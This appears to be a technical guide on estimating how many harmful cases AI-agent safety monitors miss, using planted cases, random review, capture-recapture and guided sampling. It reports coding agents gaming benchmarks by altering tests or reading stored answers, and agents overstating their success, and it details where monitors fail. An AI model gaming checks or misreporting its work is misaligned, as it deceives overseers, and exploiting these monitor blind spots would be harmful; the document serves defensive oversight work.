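Here a is the chance that a harmful case is reviewed, and b is the chance that a harmless one is. Suppose one monitor reads only an agent's commands, but a certain kind of harm shows only in the user's messages. This harm occurs in one session in 1,000, whether the commands look ordinary or odd. A second monitor reads the messages and gets half of these harmful sessions reviewed.

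| Commands | Harmless sessions reviewed | Harmful share of all sessions | Harmful share of reviewed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look ordinary | 0.1% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Look odd | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |

Reviewers rarely open sessions whose commands are ordinary unless the messages are alarming, so a third of the ones they do open are harmful. A command monitor trained on the reviewed sessions would learn to treat ordinary commands as a sign of danger. It would then rank sessions across all traffic by a pattern that exists only in the review queue.

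Schubert and colleagues found something like this in heart patients. They trained three AI models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. Among such patients, the models ranked someone who needed a stent or bypass above someone who did not 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the models ranked someone who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days above someone who did not only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These figures are not strictly comparable, because untested patients have no diagnosis and a different outcome had to be used. But models trained on heart attacks that are visible on an ECG did much better, at 68% to 71%, as the explanation predicts.

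Statistical corrections can't reliably repair the data afterwards. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail with selective labels. An adjustment can give more weight to kinds of cases that reviewers seldom read, but it has no labels to reweight for kinds they have never read.

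Automatic blocking can also hide false alarms. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses to open a suspicious account and so never finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster. If the bank counts every refusal as fraud when it trains the next model, its old false alarms are labeled as fraud in the training data. An AI operator can check for false alarms more easily, because a blocked command is still in the transcript and a reviewer can judge a sample of the blocks.

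### Planted cases

The most direct way to estimate misses is to plant harmful cases in the traffic and count how many of them reviewers recognise. The operator has to insert these cases before the first monitor to test the whole system. Adding them straight to the review queue tests only the reviewers, though it may also keep them alert.

Five planted cases a day for 30 days make 150. If reviewers recognise 105 of them, the end-to-end catch rate is 70%, and its 95% interval is:

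0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 150) = 70% ± 7 percentage points

The operator can use this rate to estimate the number of missed cases. If reviewers also confirm seven real harmful cases a day, the true total is about 7/0.7 = 10, so the system misses about three a day. Across the interval, that number ranges from about two to four. The monitors cleared some of these cases, and reviewers misjudged others or didn't have time for them.

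Recording where each planted case dropped out shows which part of the system to fix. The counts in this example are invented.

| Stage | Planted cases that arrive | Planted cases caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 150 | 126 | 84% |
| Second monitor | 126 | 112 | 89% |
| Reviewers | 112 | 105 | 94% |

The first monitor fails to flag 24 of the 45 missed cases, so lowering its threshold is the obvious thing to try. The test takes under 25 minutes of review time a day, because reviewers read fewer than four planted cases daily.

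A monthly test of 150 cases also gives only a coarse estimate of the catch rate. A drop from 70% one month to 60% the next could still be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. Splitting the cases evenly among five kinds of harm leaves 30 of each, and the margin of error on each kind's catch rate is about 16 points.

A more serious limit is that staff can only plant the kinds of harm they think of, and monitors tend to do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The 70% is therefore probably optimistic for real traffic. OpenAI combines several methods. The contents of its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company acknowledged earlier that year that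 it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic.

Planted cases can also reveal gaps in coverage if the operator sends some through every product and internal tool. A monitor that isn't connected to a tool misses everything that happens there, however good its measured catch rate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators inside AI companies test six claims about monitoring, including that it covers all internal deployments.

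The operator needs a private record of which cases were planted. Without it, staff might suspend a real account over an invented attack or count planted cases in the figures for real harm.

### Random review of unflagged cases

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. Its weakness is the rarity of misses. If three harmful cases a day go unflagged among 100,000, then 50 random reviews a day find:

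50 × 3 / 100,000 = 0.0015 missed cases a day, or one every 667 days

Those reviews would take five of the team's 30 hours a day, and finding no harmful cases would be only weak evidence that the monitors miss few. If a month of 1,500 reviews found none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.2% for the harmful share of unflagged traffic, or 200 missed cases a day.

Random review is better at finding large failures. If a new form of misuse appeared in one session in 500 and no monitor detected it, 50 random reviews a day would find an example about every ten days. A few random reviews a day may be worth keeping for that purpose, but they can't measure a catch rate when harm is this rare.

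The operator can improve the odds of finding misses by sampling some cases more heavily than others. Suppose one of the three daily misses is among the 1,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores. If reviewers check 50 of those cases at random each day, they will find a miss about once every 20 days. Since they read 5% of the group, each miss they find represents about 20, which gives an estimate of one miss a day. That estimate covers only the 1,000 high-scoring cases. The other two daily misses are among the 99,000 cases with lower scores, and the operator still needs to review some of those to have any chance of finding them.

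### Capture–recapture with two monitors

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. Quality inspectors can use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of defects. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method requires knowing how many defects each of two inspectors found alone and how many both found.

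With monitors in place of inspectors, suppose reviewers confirm 40 harmful cases that monitor A flagged and 35 that monitor B flagged, and 28 of these are the same cases. B caught 28 of A's 40, or 70%. If B also catches 70% of all harmful cases, its 35 catches imply a total of 50:

estimated total = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together the monitors caught 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different cases, so they missed an estimated three. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the true number of misses could be anything from zero to seven or eight, even if the method's assumptions hold.

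*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions for estimating a population's size from two catches. The population must not change between catches, every individual must be equally easy to catch, the catches must be independent, and the records must be matched correctly. Monitors that read the same traffic and use the same case numbers easily meet the population and matching assumptions. They rarely meet the other two, because every monitor catches blatant attacks more easily than subtle ones.

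When two lists tend to include the same individuals, the estimated total is too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes this as a frequent problem in public health and demography. In the earlier invented test on 200 harmful cases, monitor A flagged 160, B flagged 120 and both flagged 110, so the formula gives a total of about 175. The monitors found 170 between them, so the estimate implies about five misses, but they actually missed 30.

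More careful arithmetic on the same counts doesn't solve this, because there are only three counts (caught by A alone, by B alone and by both) and four unknowns (the total, the two catch rates and the strength of the dependence). *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) has the same problem in a model of dependent lists. A third monitor gives seven counts and lets the operator allow for dependence between pairs. But the usual method then assumes no further interaction among all three, and an attack that no monitor can detect is still missing from every count.

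If each monitor specialises in a different kind of harm, the monitors catch few of the same cases, so the estimate is too high rather than too low. With no shared catches, it is infinite. The operator can treat the estimate as a minimum when the monitors tend to catch the same cases.

Reviewers must also read cases that only one monitor flagged. Under an AND-rule, they read only cases that both monitors flagged, so the formula always estimates that no harmful cases were missed. In the example, they would confirm 28 cases, and the formula would give a total of 28 × 28 / 28 = 28. If reviewers have time to read only a random third of the cases with one flag, the operator should multiply the number of harmful cases found among them by three before using the formula.

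### Guided sampling

Reviewers can also start with behaviour that is unusually common in one group of cases. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that finds such behaviour in AI agents. It needs at least two groups to compare, such as two models doing the same tasks.

A language model first summarises each action in general terms, so that "read lines from a source file" looks the same in every project. Software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and calculates how densely each group fills each part of the map:

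difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

Reviewers start where the difference is largest. The tool also prioritises actions unlike those already on the list, so that reviewers don't read many near-identical ones. It doesn't determine whether an action is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks where some agents had cheated. In Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents found the answers in a project's stored history. In ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, they altered the tests that checked their work. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first clear example.

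| Tasks | Guided sampling | Random sampling | Standard outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 | 20 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 | 87 |

Guided sampling needed 6 to 23 times fewer reviews than random sampling. The outlier detector, which looks for actions that don't fit the other groups' patterns, did worse than chance on SWE-bench even though the researchers had tuned it using the right answers. Many odd actions are harmless one-offs, whereas cheating tends to recur within one group.

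The Commit0 problem was previously unknown. When the benchmark's maintainers removed the stored history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A monitor might well have missed the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 classified one such action from SWE-bench as routine until the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

Misbehaviour was much more common in the data behind these results than in the example service's traffic. On ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of the actions were clear examples of cheating. With three misses among the service's 100,000 cases, a 23-fold improvement would shorten the wait to find one from 667 days to 29, and a sixfold improvement would shorten it to 111, but there is no evidence that either gain would carry over to the service. Zhong and colleagues say that behaviour found in only a few trajectories may not form a visible cluster, and that the advantage shrinks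 when all groups misbehave equally often.

Users' reactions are a cruder guide. OpenAI used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain problems. Sampling only from a group with twice the usual rate of problems would halve the wait to about 333 days.

Guided sampling finds harmful cases faster, but it can't replace random review for measuring how common they are. Reviewers check the most suspicious places first, so the share of harmful cases they find there doesn't indicate how many there are elsewhere.

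### Maintaining the alarms

Finding a miss usually leads to a new rule or a lower threshold, and these changes accumulate over the years. Process plants accumulated alarms this way when they moved from control panels to computers. On a panel, every alarm needed its own lamp, wiring and space, so engineers added few. On a computer, an alarm costs almost nothing, and plants often added one after each mistake. The alarm standards therefore cover an alarm's whole life, from the decision to create it to its removal.

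Each monitor starts with a written record of its purpose. For a monitor that watches for deleted backups, the record might include what it looks for (deletions the user didn't authorise), what the reviewer should do (restore the files within 24 hours), and who owns the rule (the storage team). If nobody can say what a reviewer would do about an alarm, the alarm belongs in a log, where it uses no review time.

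The next step is to regularly review the few sources that cause most of the alarms. These sources change over time, so a weekly check is more useful than a large clean-up every few years.

Changes to thresholds, weights and instructions need the same care as changes to software. The operator can record the old setting, the reason for the change and its expected effect, then test the new version on stored traffic and planted cases before it affects real alarms. Making one change at a time lets the operator tell which change caused a later shift.

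An experiment by Zhong and colleagues illustrates why even an improvement that seems safe needs testing. They added six real examples of cheating to the instructions of several language-model monitors. The table gives the catch rates on ImpossibleBench at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 86.0% | 58.0% |

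The examples helped the weaker GPT-4.1 but made the best monitor much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those patterns, at the expense of its broader reasoning. An operator who tested the new instructions on GPT-4.1 and then applied them to every monitor would have lost almost a third of the best monitor's catches.

Sometimes an operator needs to silence an alarm temporarily. Plant engineers call this *shelving* and set a time limit on it. If a team is moving old files to a new system until Friday, the operator can suppress deletion alarms from that team's script until Friday evening. The monitor should keep scoring and storing these deletions so reviewers can sample them later. Without an expiry date, the exemption would outlast the move, and a harmful deletion by the same script months later would raise no alarm. A planted deletion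 from a different script can confirm that the exemption isn't wider than intended.

### Warning signs

An operator can watch for several signs between full tests. Each has more than one possible cause, including harmless ones.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms rise while traffic stays constant | A new source of false alarms, a changed monitor, or more attacks | Group alarms by source, and rescore a fixed set of old cases |
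| Precision falls | More false alarms, fewer harmful cases, or reviewers who overlook harm | Count confirmed cases and false alarms separately, and have a second person reread a sample |
| One monitor never decides an outcome | It duplicates another monitor, its threshold or weight is wrong, or it has stopped running | Recalculate past alarms without it, and give it a case it should flag |
| Reviewers clear nearly everything | Harm is rare, the rule is too loose, or reviewers are tired or copying the monitors | Put planted cases directly into the queue |
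| One stage misses planted cases | Its threshold is too high, it doesn't recognise that kind of harm, or it receives incomplete text | Run the missed cases through that stage alone and inspect its input and scores |

When the alarm count changes, rescoring old cases shows whether the monitor or the traffic has changed. If the old cases get different scores, the monitor has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model behind it. If their scores stay the same, the traffic has changed.

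Short-term changes in precision are often noise. Five confirmed cases a day add up to 35 a week, with a margin of error of about 33%, so a 25% fall from one week to the next is weak evidence of a real decline. Over a month, the margin narrows to about 16%.

About 98% of alarms in the example service are harmless, so reviewers who clear 98% of them may be doing their job perfectly. We can tell them apart from reviewers who have stopped reading carefully only by testing both on cases with known answers.

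A monitor that never changes an outcome may still be worth running as a backup if the others could fail. The operator can check whether it works as one by replaying past traffic with each of the other monitors switched off in turn. If removing the monitor still changes no outcomes, running it is hard to justify.

### When models or traffic change

If traffic grows but its mix stays the same, every monitor keeps its catch rate and false-alarm rate. The operator then has to raise the alarm threshold or hire more reviewers, but the weights remain correct.

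If harmful cases become more common but are otherwise no different, the likelihood ratios don't change, so the cases stay in the same order. Suppose harmful cases rise from 10 to 100 a day under the rule that catches 53% of them with about 300 false alarms. The number of alarms grows only from 305 to about 353, but the chance that an alarm is for a harmful case rises from under 2% to 15%, which is a reason to pay for more reviews.

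Base rates can differ widely between groups of users. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used the same language-model judges on two collections of coding sessions and found severe cases of an agent overstating its success in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. A monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 59% at the higher rate and 7% at the lower one. If a team's own sessions had the lower rate, testing the monitor on the public sessions would lead it to underestimate the share of its alerts that would be false.

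New kinds of harmless traffic can require new weights. Suppose a security firm joins the service and monitor A's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, while B's and C's stay the same. In the weighted rule, a flag from A should now add ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.8 instead of 4.4. Cases that only B flags should then rank above cases that only A flags, instead of below them. Raising the alarm threshold without changing the weights would reduce the number of reviews but leave these cases in the wrong order. The operator could instead set a separate threshold for the security firm, so that its traffic doesn't lower A's weight for everyone else.

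Replacing the monitored AI system calls for a full retest. Probes have to be retrained because the new model's internal activations represent information differently. Monitors that read text may still work, but the new model may explain its actions differently or make different mistakes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI measured recall on GPT-6 Astra with three monitors: one that saw the model's written reasoning without its actions, one that saw its actions without the reasoning, and one that saw both. Testing each source of evidence separately shows which monitors should get less weight after the change.

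Replacing the model behind a monitor can shift all of the monitor's scores. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same ordinary traffic and set the new threshold to flag the same share of cases as before. This keeps the workload steady, but the two versions may catch different attacks, so the operator should rerun the planted cases. The operator should also recount how often the new version flags the same cases as each of the other monitors, because a more accurate monitor that makes the same mistakes as another may need a lower weight than the one it replaced.
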